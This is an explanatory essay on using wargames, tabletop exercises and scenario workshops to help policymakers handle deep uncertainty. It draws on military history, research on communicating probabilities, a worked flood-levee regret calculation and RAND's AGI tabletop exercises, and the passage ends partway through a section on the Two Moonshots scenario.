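# Using wargames and scenario exercises to help policymakers understand deep uncertainty

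## Deep uncertainty and the kinds of exercise used in policy

In a wargame or scenario exercise, participants face an invented situation, decide what to do, and then deal with the consequences. Armed forces have used wargames for about two hundred years to train officers and test plans. Companies, emergency services, aid organisations and universities now run them too, and governments use wargames and similar exercises for questions that have little to do with battle, such as floods or new technologies. In policy, these exercises are of most interest when forecasts are of little help because of what researchers call deep uncertainty. Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how good or bad those outcomes would be.

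### Risk and deep uncertainty

A car insurer does not know whether a particular driver will crash next year, but it can estimate from the records of many thousands of similar drivers roughly how many of them will, which is enough to set a premium. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases like this, where calculation or past statistics show how outcomes are spread across a group and pooling the cases removes most of the doubt. He used "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that nobody can form a group of similar cases to count.

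Unlike the insurer, a government planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no past cases to consult. AGI is a hypothetical AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, and RAND, an American research organisation, has run games about it. Experts disagree about what would count as AGI, how fast economies would respond and which firms or governments would move first. Even if they settled all of that, they could still disagree about which outcomes were better.

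Knight saw that someone facing a single decision still turns an opinion into something like odds and acts on them as if they were measured, and he thought this made no practical difference. It matters more when several parties have to decide together, because each has its own odds. The modern definition of deep uncertainty, from Lempert, Popper and Bankes's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), includes such disagreement. Deep uncertainty exists where analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that links the forces shaping the future, the probabilities of the key quantities in that model, or the value of the outcomes. One problem can contain both ordinary and deep uncertainty. In climate policy, they suggest, scientists might converge on a probability distribution for how strongly the climate reacts to greenhouse gases, but no evidence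 will settle the odds that some new technology makes cutting emissions cheap. Where the evidence leaves room, they expect each party to choose the probabilities that favour the policy it already wanted.

Later writers have widened the definition of deep uncertainty. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, an article on planning that draws on work by Warren Walker, Marjolijn Haasnoot and others, adds disagreement about where the system begins and ends. It also adds decisions that interact with the system over time and so can't be judged separately. A town that builds a sea wall, for instance, encourages people to build houses behind it, which changes the choice later officials will face. The article treats deep uncertainty as a variety of "wicked problem", a planners' term for a problem whose formulation is in dispute. It concedes that the computer methods specialists have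 developed for such cases need a fairly precise description of the system before they can start, and that the parties may be arguing about that description.

An exercise needs only some people, a situation and a choice to begin, which is less than a model needs. This is an advantage, but a smaller one than it looks, because whoever writes the situation also describes a system, usually less openly than a modeller must.

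### From invitation to report

Suppose a transport ministry wants to understand what it would face if driverless lorries took over most road freight within five years. The ministry is the sponsor, the body that commissions the exercise and usually pays for it. It must first state its problem. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* says designers should not proceed until the sponsor has done this, and should limit the objectives to three or four. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) also asks sponsors to stay open to results they dislike, which they find harder.

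A small team then writes the scenario, a course of events that provides the setting for decisions and is not a forecast. The team also chooses the roles and tests the exercise on colleagues. The players invited here might be officials, a haulage boss, a union officer, an insurer and a police chief, some playing their own job and others somebody else's. Each player or team receives a role and goals. A facilitator explains the rules, keeps time and makes sure that the players make decisions, which groups of senior people often avoid on their own. NATO Allied Command Transformation recommends a facilitator in each room when teams sit separately.

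Play proceeds in turns, each consisting of new information, then decisions, then consequences. A turn may represent an hour or a year. The new information often comes as an inject, a piece of news that the organisers give the players. In this case, it might be a report that a driverless lorry has killed three people on a motorway. The teams confer and act, and the next step, called adjudication, determines the result. An expert may rule on it, the players may agree on it, or the organisers may consult a fixed table or a computer model. The next turn starts from that result.

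After play, the participants hold a debrief, a structured discussion to work out what happened and why. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that some games hold debriefs daily and others only at the end, and it recommends keeping a running log of lessons because people forget them by the end. The final step is the after-action report, a written account of events and lessons. In *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, the British military's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub promises preliminary findings within 48 to 72 hours and a formal report typically in two to four weeks.

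These reports give limited evidence of what the players came to understand, because they contain the conclusions and little of the discussion that produced them. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and helps to run its archive of old games, said in an interview with the institution that stenographers took verbatim notes in the 1960s, so a reader can still follow the players' frustration and their reasons. She said modern reports are polished summaries written for the sponsor, and they tend to leave out embarrassing remarks.

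### Kinds of exercise

The names for the different kinds of exercise are unreliable. Schneider defines a wargame as having human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario, but when she began collecting old games, she found that this definition did not fit much of what people had historically called wargaming. It is more useful to ask who makes the decisions in an exercise and how those decisions lead to consequences.

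| Kind | Who decides | How consequences arise |
|---|---|---|
| Wargame | Players in roles, usually with competing goals | Umpires, rules or a model work out the result, and the next turn starts from it |
| Tabletop exercise | Participants, who say what they or their organisation would do | Largely from the script: the facilitator brings the next inject, with limited regard to what the group chose |
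| Role-play joined to a computer model | Players in roles, often negotiating with one another | The players' choices become inputs to the model, and its output returns to them |
| Scenario workshop | Nobody inside the story; the participants write several futures | The group reasons out how each policy would fare in each future |

The distinction between the first two rows matters most, but it is blurred in practice. Rex Brynen, a McGill University political scientist quoted by the UK Ministry of Defence, separates games from structured discussions that have "no causal interactivity, adversarial play, or temporal consequences to actions". By that test, most tabletop exercises are discussions. The Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub prefers a spectrum, from facilitated discussion through tabletop and enhanced tabletop exercises to the full adversarial wargame. NATO Allied Command Transformation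 uses a still broader definition. It counts even a facilitated seminar with no formal adjudication as a wargame, provided that the players make decisions, face some friction and have to respond to the consequences of their decisions. It excludes simulations in which software makes all the choices.

A scenario workshop is related to these exercises, but its participants stand outside the story. Lempert and colleagues describe a widely used method. The group names the decision to be made, such as whether to build a factory, and lists the outside forces that could affect it. It ranks those forces by importance and uncertainty, and uses the top few to define different futures, commonly three or four. The group then writes a plot for each future, checks that it is plausible and names it. Finally, it tests its policies against the whole set. Some participants may find a given story very unlikely,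 but none should be able to prove it impossible.

Lempert and colleagues object that any small set of scenarios is arbitrary and may well leave out the future that actually happens. The objection applies more strongly to wargames, because one run of a game follows a single path, while a scenario workshop produces several futures. Different players starting from the same position would take a different path, so the UK Ministry of Defence warns against drawing lessons from a single run.

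### A short history

Modern wargaming began in Prussia. Two officers, von Reiswitz and his son, devised rules for representing tactical manoeuvres, and the army adopted their *Kriegsspiel* ("war game") in 1824 after a demonstration to the chief of its general staff. Other armies copied it, and some used it for planning as well as training. In 1905 the British general J. M. Grierson spent five months gaming a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In the game only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. The UK Ministry of Defence credits this result with reshaping British mobilisation plans before 1914, but its handbook is partly meant to promote wargaming and offers no other explanation. The handbook also cites the American admiral Chester Nimitz's 1950 remark that the US Navy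 had gamed the war with Japan so often that nothing in it came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks, which nobody had thought to put into a game.

In the 1950s RAND adapted wargaming from battlefields to foreign policy by having experts play governments in a crisis, with far less use of maps and combat tables. MIT took up these political-military games, and researchers there surveyed participants in 1965. The best-known descendants are the US government's Sigma games on Vietnam, which ran from 1962 to 1967. In the two 1964 games, a working group of colonels, brigadier generals and senior civilians met daily for two weeks and made recommendations to a cabinet of principals that included the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the head of the CIA, John McCone. A control group decided how effective the bombing was, how public opinion moved and how North Vietnam responded. In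 the games, gradual escalation failed to defeat the Viet Cong and the war became long and expensive. Schneider argues that the games foretold the course of the real war, but that senior players ignored them and kept arguing for the same policies. Both military handbooks insist that wargames do not predict. Both positions can be right, because the control group may have judged Vietnam correctly even though nobody in 1964 could have known that from the game alone.

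Scenario planning developed separately, and its best-known example is the oil company Shell. In the usual account, which Lempert and colleagues repeat, Shell coped better than its rivals with the oil-price collapse of the 1980s because its managers had already thought through such a fall. The account comes from Peter Schwartz, who had run scenario planning at Shell, so it is more a practitioner's testimony than a test of the method. In the 1990s RAND combined the two traditions in its "Day After" exercises, first on nuclear proliferation and later on attacks on computer networks. Participants worked through a crisis set some years ahead, then returned to the present and asked what they should do now to prevent it or prepare for it.

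### Three purposes

People run exercises for three different reasons, and judging one kind by the standards of another causes much confusion. Some exercises train people in a known procedure. When a hospital rehearses its evacuation plan, for example, the organisers check whether staff follow it. NATO Allied Command Transformation reserves the word "exercise" for roughly this activity and contrasts it with wargames, where players are free to depart from the plan.

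Other exercises produce findings for analysts. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, present games as a way to study rare events and decisions that scholars can seldom observe. The players are the source of the data in such games, and repetition matters a great deal. Schneider's series on cyber weaknesses in nuclear command ran for three years with 580 players in about 115 teams. In those games, cyber operations drove escalation by giving players misplaced confidence rather than the fear one might have expected. The Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub takes the analysts' view further, holding that the usable output matters and the gaming itself does not.

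The remaining purpose, which matters most under deep uncertainty, is to change how the players see a problem. The value comes from playing, so the players should be the people who will later make or shape the real decision. Francis McHugh, who wrote the US Naval War College's manual on gaming, advised designers in 1966 to aim a game at either decision-making experience or decision-making information, not both equally. Changing the players' view falls under experience, as does training, but unlike in training, nobody, including the organisers, knows the right answer, so success is much harder to recognise. An official may leave the driverless-lorry exercise having noticed for the first time that insurers could halt the whole rollout. That insight is useful even if the scenario never happens, but no checklist would have included it.

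A simulation game helped local decision-makers in New Zealand adopt an approach to flood planning that keeps several future options open. Lawrence and Haasnoot (2016), in *What it took to catalyse uptake of dynamic adaptive pathways planning*, followed them for four years as they worked on a real decision. The game first made them aware of the approach, and they later experimented with it and took it up. Lawrence and Haasnoot also credit the adviser who introduced the game, a new way of presenting the changing flood risk, and outside events and reports, so it is unknown how much the game would have changed without them.

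## Choosing between a probability range and an exercise

Most advice about an uncertain future reaches policymakers as an estimate with a range around it. A range takes a minute to read, while an exercise takes weeks of preparation and several hours of senior people's time, so an exercise needs a justification. The usual one is that a range would leave out something the decision depends on. Whether that is true depends on how the analyst produced the range.

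### What an error bar covers

An error bar is a line or bracket on a chart that marks the uncertainty of an estimate. Suppose a river authority has recorded the highest water level in each of 100 years. The levels average 4 metres, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a single year from the average) of 1 metre. One common kind of error bar, the 95% confidence interval, shows the uncertainty in the average. It extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations, here 0.1 metres, so the bar runs from about 3.8 to 4.2 metres. A 95% prediction interval shows the uncertainty in the level for a single new year. It extends about 1.96 standard deviations to each side, from about 2 to 6 metres. *Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty* (2020) describes both kinds, which look alike on a chart. An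 official who mistook the confidence interval for the prediction interval would think a 5-metre flood almost impossible, but if the levels follow a bell curve, the water reaches 5 metres or more in about one year in six.

Readers tend to misread the bar even when they know which kind it is. The 95% describes the method, so if many teams each took a fresh sample and drew a 95% bar in the same way, about 95% of the bars would contain the true average. The Psychonomic Society's *The 95% Stepford Interval* explains that it is a fallacy to say the true average has a 95% chance of lying within one particular bar, such as 3.8 to 4.2 metres. Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers (2018) cite an earlier study in which researchers accepted, on average, more than three out of six false statements about confidence intervals.

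In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia and colleagues (2005) invited researchers who had published articles in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to adjust a figure on a website until two averages with error bars looked just far enough apart to be statistically significant. Many of the 473 who responded had severe misconceptions about how the bars relate to significance, and many did not properly distinguish confidence intervals from bars of one standard error. For two big, independent groups with equal standard errors, when the difference is just significant, the confidence intervals still overlap by more than a quarter of their length, while the one-standard-error bars do not touch. The study did not test officials, but there is little reason to think that officials with less statistical training would do better.

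Clearer charts and some training could cure these mistakes. Even a reader who makes none of them faces another problem, which a short formula makes visible. Let Y be an outcome, such as a future with severe floods, and let M be a model, meaning a description of how the system works. Then

P(Y) = Σ P(Y | M) × P(M), summed over every model M.

P(Y | M) is the chance of outcome Y if model M is right, and P(M) is the chance that M is right. Suppose there are two models of the river's future. In one, rainfall stays much as it was over the past century, and the chance of severe floods is 0.1. In the other, a warmer climate moves the storm tracks, and the chance is 0.7. Someone who gives the models equal weight gets an overall chance of 0.4. Someone who gives the steady-rainfall model a weight of 0.9 gets 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.16.

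Suppose the authority publishes a chart based on the steady-rainfall model alone, with an estimate of 0.1 and a bar from 0.07 to 0.13. The bar covers uncertainty within that model, such as from having only 100 years of records. It leaves out P(M), in effect setting it to 1 for the chosen model and 0 for the other. More records would shorten the bar, but it would still leave out P(M).

Under deep uncertainty, people often disagree about P(M), the probability that model M is right. The sum also has to include every model that might be right, and nobody has the complete list. If analysts put 80% of their weight on the steady-rainfall model, which gives a 10% chance of severe floods, and guess that 20% should go to possibilities nobody has described, the overall chance of severe floods could be anything from 8% to 28%, because the undescribed possibilities might make severe floods impossible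 or certain.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, draw a related distinction for intelligence work between the probability that a judgement is true and analysts' confidence in making it. Two advisers may both put the probability of severe floods at 40%, one using a long record and a model that everyone accepts, the other averaging two models that cannot both be right. A minister would want to know how each adviser reached the figure, because next year's data will hardly change the first estimate but could shift the second towards 10% or 70% if they favour one of the models.

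### Where numbers work

Weather forecasting shows how useful probabilities can be when nobody disputes the model. In the experiments reported in Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, students ran a road maintenance company through a simulated winter. LeClerc (2014), *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes one such game, in which 304 students each decided on 120 nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money. Not salting cost $6,000 if the temperature fell to freezing and nothing otherwise. The average cost of not salting was therefore $6,000 times the probability of freezing, so salting was cheaper on average once that probability passed one-sixth, or about 17%.

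Some students saw only a predicted temperature. Others also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100. Another group saw the temperature with advice on whether to salt, calculated from the 17% threshold. LeClerc scored each decision by its long-run average cost, which removes luck, and compared that with the cost of the best possible decision. In his main comparison of 150 students, those who saw only a temperature lost about $330 a night more than necessary. The excess loss was $223 for those who saw a percentage and $205 for those who saw a number of days out of 100. The advice produced no significant improvement ($293), although a student who always followed it would have made the best decision every night.

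The students with percentages did better overall because they wasted less salt. On nights when salting was the better choice, however, they gambled on not salting 65% of the time, against 51% for students who saw only the temperature. LeClerc notes that people sometimes read a low probability as no risk at all. This is awkward for flood planners, who often need people to act when the chance of disaster is low.

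Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will cost them the public's trust, and earlier research gave them some grounds for this. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a re-analysis of several studies in which between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) then reported four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, some participants read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be higher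 or lower.

Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by a small amount, 0.15 standard deviations, while the sentence lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people who produced the number hardly changed when readers saw a range. On the BBC site, a range around the unemployment rate had no measurable effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with COVID-19 hospital figures among 10,519 people in 12 countries.

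These results are a good reason to publish ranges, but ranges may preserve trust partly because many readers overlook them. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, readers did not rate the figure as more or less uncertain. In a separate British study, Kerr and colleagues gave some participants a forecast of about 591 COVID-19 deaths a day for the coming week. Participants who also saw the range, 371 to 1,081, rated the forecast no more uncertain than those who did not.

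In these experiments, the sentence that most damaged trust admitted uncertainty without saying how much. An honest analyst has to say something close to that when nobody can defend a range, which gives analysts a reason to publish a neat range from a single model instead. An exercise is another way to convey the uncertainty, although none of these experiments compared an exercise with a range.

Intelligence agencies have avoided numbers because they worry that a precise-looking probability will make leaders too bold. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this with 407 national security officials at two American military colleges. The officials read about proposed operations, such as a raid on a compound in Syria to free hostages. Some officials, chosen at random, read that the hostages were "likely" to be there, while others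 read that the chance was 65%. The other estimates were also given in words to some officials and as percentages to others.

In a sample of 199 officials, numerical probabilities lowered average support for the raid from 5.33 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale and raised support for waiting for more information from 3.14 to 4.11. In the other sample, of 208 officials who judged several operations, support fell by only 0.10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Numbers did not make officials bolder overall in either sample. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the officials who became more cautious had thought harder about the risks or disliked acting on numbers.

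The officials did worse when they had to produce the probabilities themselves. Friedman and colleagues asked the 208 to judge 35 statements about world affairs, and those who answered in percentages were about 14% less accurate than those who chose from seven phrases such as "very likely". Those using percentages tended to give more extreme answers. The weakest assessors accounted for most of the loss in accuracy, and the better half of the sample showed no significant difference.

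In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) later collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 57% of the time. Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.280. Those who first spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest. That is a large improvement for two minutes of reading, but even these officials would have scored better on average by answering 50% every time.

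These were quick answers to a survey, and officials may do better in careful staff work. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts on the Middle East, which found them underconfident. He suggests that wargames could show whether the bias persists when people work in groups and try harder, but designers would have to build a very large number of probability judgements into the games to measure it.

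Together, the experiments support using numbers where forecasters often make the same kind of prediction and can check the results, as with weather. They give much less support for using numbers on questions where nobody has ever been able to score a forecast. Probabilities for those questions usually come from a panel of experts, and Friedman's findings on officials suggest that the panel's ranges will be too narrow.

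### A levee, a staged plan or nothing

A planner can learn a lot from a rough calculation, and it is worth doing one before arranging an exercise. Suppose a town has to decide how to protect itself from its river. It can build a full levee now, do nothing, or follow a staged plan, with a low bank now, land in reserve, and a higher bank later if the river rises. New Zealand officials faced a broadly similar choice on the Hutt River. The costs below are invented and in millions.

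| Option | Cost, mild future | Cost, severe future | Regret, mild future | Regret, severe future | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levee now | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Staged plan | 30 | 75 | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Nothing | 0 | 200 | 0 | 140 | 140 |

The regret columns can be calculated without probabilities. An option's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the cheapest option in that future. In the mild future the cheapest option is to do nothing, at 0, so the levee has a regret of 60 and the staged plan 30. In the severe future the cheapest option is the levee, at 60, so the staged plan has a regret of 15 and doing nothing 140. A planner who wants to minimize the greatest regret chooses the staged plan.

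Other planners will want to use probabilities. If p is the chance of the severe future, the levee costs 60 on average, the staged plan costs 30 + 45p and doing nothing costs 200p. Doing nothing costs the same as the staged plan when 200p = 30 + 45p, so p is about 0.19. The staged plan costs the same as the levee when 30 + 45p = 60, so p is about 0.67. Doing nothing is therefore cheapest when p is below 0.19, the staged plan is cheapest between 0.19 and 0.67, and the levee is cheapest above 0.67.

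The town can use these thresholds to tell whether a dispute matters. If one adviser puts p at 0.3 and another at 0.6, they can stop arguing, because the staged plan is cheapest on both views. Much of the dispute between the two rainfall models doesn't matter either. Doing nothing is cheapest under the steady-rainfall model alone (p = 0.1), and the levee is cheapest under the storm-track model alone (p = 0.7). But if w is the weight on the storm-track model, p is 0.1 + 0.6w, and the staged plan is cheapest for any w between about 0.16 and 0.94. Advisers whose weights fall within that range would choose the same plan, so they don't need an exercise to settle the weights.

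The table can mislead, though, if it leaves out an option or a future. Suppose the town could move the few dozen houses on the lowest ground, at a cost of 20 in the mild future and 50 in the severe one. This would be cheaper than both the levee and the staged plan in both futures, but the calculations above don't include it. The table might also omit a future in which the great flood comes in year five, before the town has raised the bank. The staged plan might then cost 180 and the levee still 60. The staged plan's greatest regret would be 120, and the levee would become the choice with the smallest greatest regret.

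The analysis can also leave out a decision that someone else will make. The staged plan depends on a town council agreeing to raise the bank, perhaps twenty years from now. By then people may have built on the reserved land and may object. Suppose the staged plan costs 170 instead of 75 if the council refuses and the severe future arrives. If the council is certain to refuse, the plan's average cost is 30 + 140p, and it is never the cheapest option, because doing nothing costs less when p is below 0.3 and the levee costs less when p is above 0.3. If the council's decision is uncertain, the staged plan is cheapest for some values of p only if the chance of refusal is below about 58%.

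*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) recommends that planners decide in advance which signs to watch and what level of each should trigger the next step. This makes it harder to refuse the next step, but somebody still has to take it when a sign reaches that level.

All of these can be added to the table as extra rows and columns once someone has thought of them. But even a careful team may miss them, because people are poor at listing what has not occurred to them, as the economist Thomas Schelling observed, and the team's members usually share a profession and an employer. In an exercise, a player has to act as the future council, with homeowners in the room who do not want a higher bank in front of their windows. The player may well refuse to raise the bank, and may then explain what would have changed the decision, such as buying the land outright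 at the start.

One refusal in one run of an exercise shows that refusal is possible and perhaps why it happens, but not whether its probability is above or below 58%. An exercise can therefore add a possible outcome to the table, but it can't supply the probabilities.

### Which to use

In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016), the RAND analyst Elizabeth Bartels offers sponsors the rule of thumb that a wargame is not the best approach if they want a number as the answer. She thinks games work best on problems that involve human decisions in conflict, and that sponsors should use them to learn, not to prove things. Her advice rules out some bad uses, but it does not tell a sponsor how to handle a partly numerical problem. For that, it helps to ask whether the parties accept the same model and whose choices will decide the outcome.

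A probability range is enough when the parties accept the model. A transport ministry that wants to know how many crashes to expect from driverless lorries on a certain motorway should ask statisticians, provided that they have enough test data. The answer also depends on the choices of other drivers, but there are so many drivers that their choices average out in the data. An exercise is better suited to exploring what a few powerful actors might do, such as insurers who could halt the rollout, because their choices do not average out and there is no long record of them.

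An exercise also suits cases where the parties disagree about what the problem is. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* argues that the solutions people have or prefer partly shape how they see a problem, as well as the reverse. A ministry that writes technical standards will tend to see driverless lorries as a road safety problem, while a union will tend to see them as a jobs problem. Each can commission an excellent probability range for its own question without changing the other's view. In an exercise, they at least have to respond to each other's version of the problem.

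When people disagree about how a system works but can each write their view down as a model, analysts can test every plan in all of the models without running an exercise. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* cites a study of policies against homegrown terrorism that used three models, each built on a rival explanation of where the terrorists come from. It also describes robust decision making, a method in which analysts run candidate plans through a very large number of scenarios, find the conditions in which each plan performs badly, and then revise the plans. Knowing when a plan fails can be more useful to planners than a single probability range, and nobody has to agree on how likely each model is. The method is less helpful when the outcome depends on how a few people react to the plan and to one another, because the modeller has to decide those reactions beforehand.

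Many policy problems call for both a probability range and an exercise, because people may agree on a model but disagree about the choices that go into it. Hydrologists may agree on how far the water will rise behind a bank of a given height, while the council, farmers and developers disagree about whether to build the bank. Here the players should make the choices and the model should calculate the water level, with its range. In the role-play World Climate, for example, delegates negotiate emissions cuts and a climate model calculates the resulting temperature. The range can then affect the play, since a team may gamble on the low end and have to deal with the high end.

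Bartels advises running the exercise early, while the nature of the problem is still unclear, because a game can then suggest new ways of seeing it for later analysis to follow up. Once the stakeholders are reasonably sure of their approach, new ideas come too late to change the decision. One of Friedman's experiments gives another reason to start early. He gave some officials a statement, such as that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and gave others its reverse. The two average probabilities should have added up to 100% at most, but over 280 such questions they came to 110%, because people tended to favour the statement they were given. An agency that has already picked a plan will ask how likely that plan is to succeed, and will probably overestimate its chances. It is less likely to make that mistake while it still has several options open.

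Running a game early also has drawbacks. The organisers know less, so the scenario is vaguer, and it may not be clear who will be in charge when the real decision comes. Bartels recommends linking a game to other games and studies, each covering a small part of the problem, but she warns that a badly planned series can produce contradictory results that offices then use against one another. Good designers and suitable players are also scarce. The river town could sensibly start with a half-day game before any engineer draws a levee, then use the cost table with any rows and columns the game has added, and hold a larger exercise only if it still cannot tell what a future council would do.

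## Writing the scenario and planning the turns

The river town needs a scenario before it can hold its half-day game. UK government guidance tells exercise planners to settle the objectives and audience first, then use them to develop the scenario and its main events. Many writers are tempted to start with the flood because it is more fun to invent. RAND's exercises on AGI are a good example to study because RAND has explained many of its design choices and used the same format with many groups.

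### RAND's "Day After" format

The format dates from the early 1990s, when RAND wanted to know how the people who support policymaking in Washington would respond to the spread of nuclear weapons. In *"The Day After..." Study*, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) explain why they rejected other methods. A literature review would have covered only people who publish. Interviews would have taken too long, and a questionnaire would have produced percentages that looked more precise than they were. They also considered a two-sided game, with one team playing the United States and another a new nuclear power. But each game might have unfolded differently, making the results hard to compare, and the researchers would have been too busy running the games to watch the players.

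In one series of exercises on nuclear crises, groups of 6 to 12 people acted as advisers to the president and wrote a memo at each of three steps. The first step was set on "the day of" a critical change in the nuclear situation, and the second on "the day after" someone had used a nuclear weapon. The third went back to "the day before", months or years earlier, and asked what the country could do now to make such a crisis less likely. The four scenarios concerned the Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia, and 239 people took part in at least one. In 1995 RAND applied the method to attacks on computer networks, in sessions of about four hours that Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) describe in *Strategic Information Warfare*.

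The AGI version is shorter. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour tabletop exercise for 10 to 16 people, who do not have to prepare. They usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials that advises the US president, and the facilitator chairs the meeting as national security adviser. After an expert briefs them on a crisis, the players discuss courses of action prepared by their imaginary staffs and recommend a response to the president. In the second turn, the situation changes, usually for the worse, and the facilitator asks the players to reassess their recommendation. Some sessions end with a backcast, in which players work back from the crisis and ask what could have prevented it or softened its effects.

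Nobody knows what form AGI will take or whom it will affect, so Smith and colleagues wanted ideas from people with many kinds of experience. RAND can repeat a two-hour session with no homework for many groups. By October 2025, according to Girven, who works on the series, the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. That is 13 or 14 players a session, if each lasted two hours. RAND now reports hundreds of simulations on its page about the "Day After" AGI games. These figures show that busy people will come to such sessions.

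### Planning a session step by step

A designer should start by writing one sentence on what the players should understand by the end. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study of why professional military games fail, advises designers to ask both what the sponsor wants to learn and what it wants to convey to the players. RAND's AGI exercises mostly serve the sponsor's learning. Analysts look for the issues that most affected the players' decisions, and for the capabilities and plans the players wished they had. But the exercises also rest on an idea that officials could usefully take away, that US policy on AGI will probably develop through crises rather than through rules written in advance. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) makes the same case from history, with examples such as the September 11 attacks, which reversed the George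 W. Bush administration's plan to reduce American commitments abroad.

For the river town, the sentence might be "The staged plan depends on a council that does not exist yet." This states a dependency, and the designer can write it without deciding which plan is best. Writing "The levee is the safest choice" would commit the designer to a conclusion before anyone had played.

The designer next chooses a decision for the players to make. It should be one that real people could face, and making it should force players to confront the point of the exercise. In the town's exercise, it would be better to make players the future council and ask whether to raise the bank this year than to ask them to choose between a levee, a staged plan and nothing, because the staged plan depends on that vote. RAND asks players for a recommendation to the president. They represent the interests of their assigned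 post but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

The staff-written options help fit this decision into two hours, and real committees also work from staff papers. In the 1995 sessions, the groups revised a draft memo instead of writing one from scratch. But players may never think of an option that nobody wrote down. Weuve and colleagues list this among the ways a scenario can fail, unless the game's purpose requires the restriction. A designer can reduce the problem by telling players they may combine or rewrite the options and giving them time to do so.

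The setting also needs a date. RAND generally sets its crises 12 to 18 months ahead because AI is improving so fast that it wanted to see what a crisis could look like soon. Players assume that politics, foreign relations and technical weaknesses are much as they are today, except where the scenario says otherwise, so they need much less briefing. But a near date soon passes. RAND began running its Robot Insurgency scenario, about a huge cyberattack, in spring 2025 and set it in late 2025 and early 2026. Anyone using it now has to change the date and check whether its other assumptions still hold.

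A game about slow changes needs to cover a longer period. The two turns in the Atlantic Council's *Competitive Strategy Insights from Wargames* (2020) cover 2025 to 2030 and 2030 to 2035. The town's vote may be twenty years away, so the game's designer has to jump ahead to it and tell the players what has happened in the meantime. The river has reached the level that was supposed to trigger the second stage, and families now live on the land held in reserve.

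The designer then decides what the players know. Weuve and colleagues warn that if the briefing leaves out too much, players cannot make the kind of decision real officials would make. If it is too complete, players know more than real officials would, and a very specific detail can draw their attention to one response. The designer can sort every statement in the briefing into facts, claims made by characters, and matters left open. In the town's game, past river levels are facts, two hydrologists' conflicting forecasts for the next ten years are claims, and whether the families would sue is left open.

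Players also need to know what they are trying to achieve. Weuve and colleagues give the example of a player who wins by starting a global war, because the designers thought avoiding one was common sense and never said so.

To plan the second turn, the designer can write down the answer most groups are likely to give in the first and ask what news would make a sensible person reconsider it. The news should undermine an assumption behind that answer, since players learn little from plain bad luck. Suppose a town upstream raises its river bank, which sends more water downstream. A council that voted to raise its bank now finds the new height too low, and one that refused now faces a larger risk than it accepted. Because the news affects both choices, the players cannot complain that the organisers simply made theirs fail.

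The designer should write the closing questions before the session and set aside time for them, because discussion of the crisis will otherwise use up the two hours. RAND asks every group to look back at its first response but includes the backcast only in some sessions. In the 1990s the return to the present was a full step with its own memo, and RAND put it last so that the problems would still be fresh in the players' minds. Dropping this step saves time but removes the part of the exercise that deals with decisions officials can make now.

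A standard list of questions may not serve the same purpose. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2020) suggests that facilitators ask about achievements, gaps, next steps and what people got out of the exercise. These questions suit an organisation that is checking its readiness. The river town would do better to ask what today's council could have done to change the future council's vote.

### How the Two Moonshots scenario carries uncertainty

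Two Moonshots, one of the AGI scenarios, opens with US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a "moonshot", an all-out programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI, and it asks for direct government support. A separate report, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), describes what happened in six runs.

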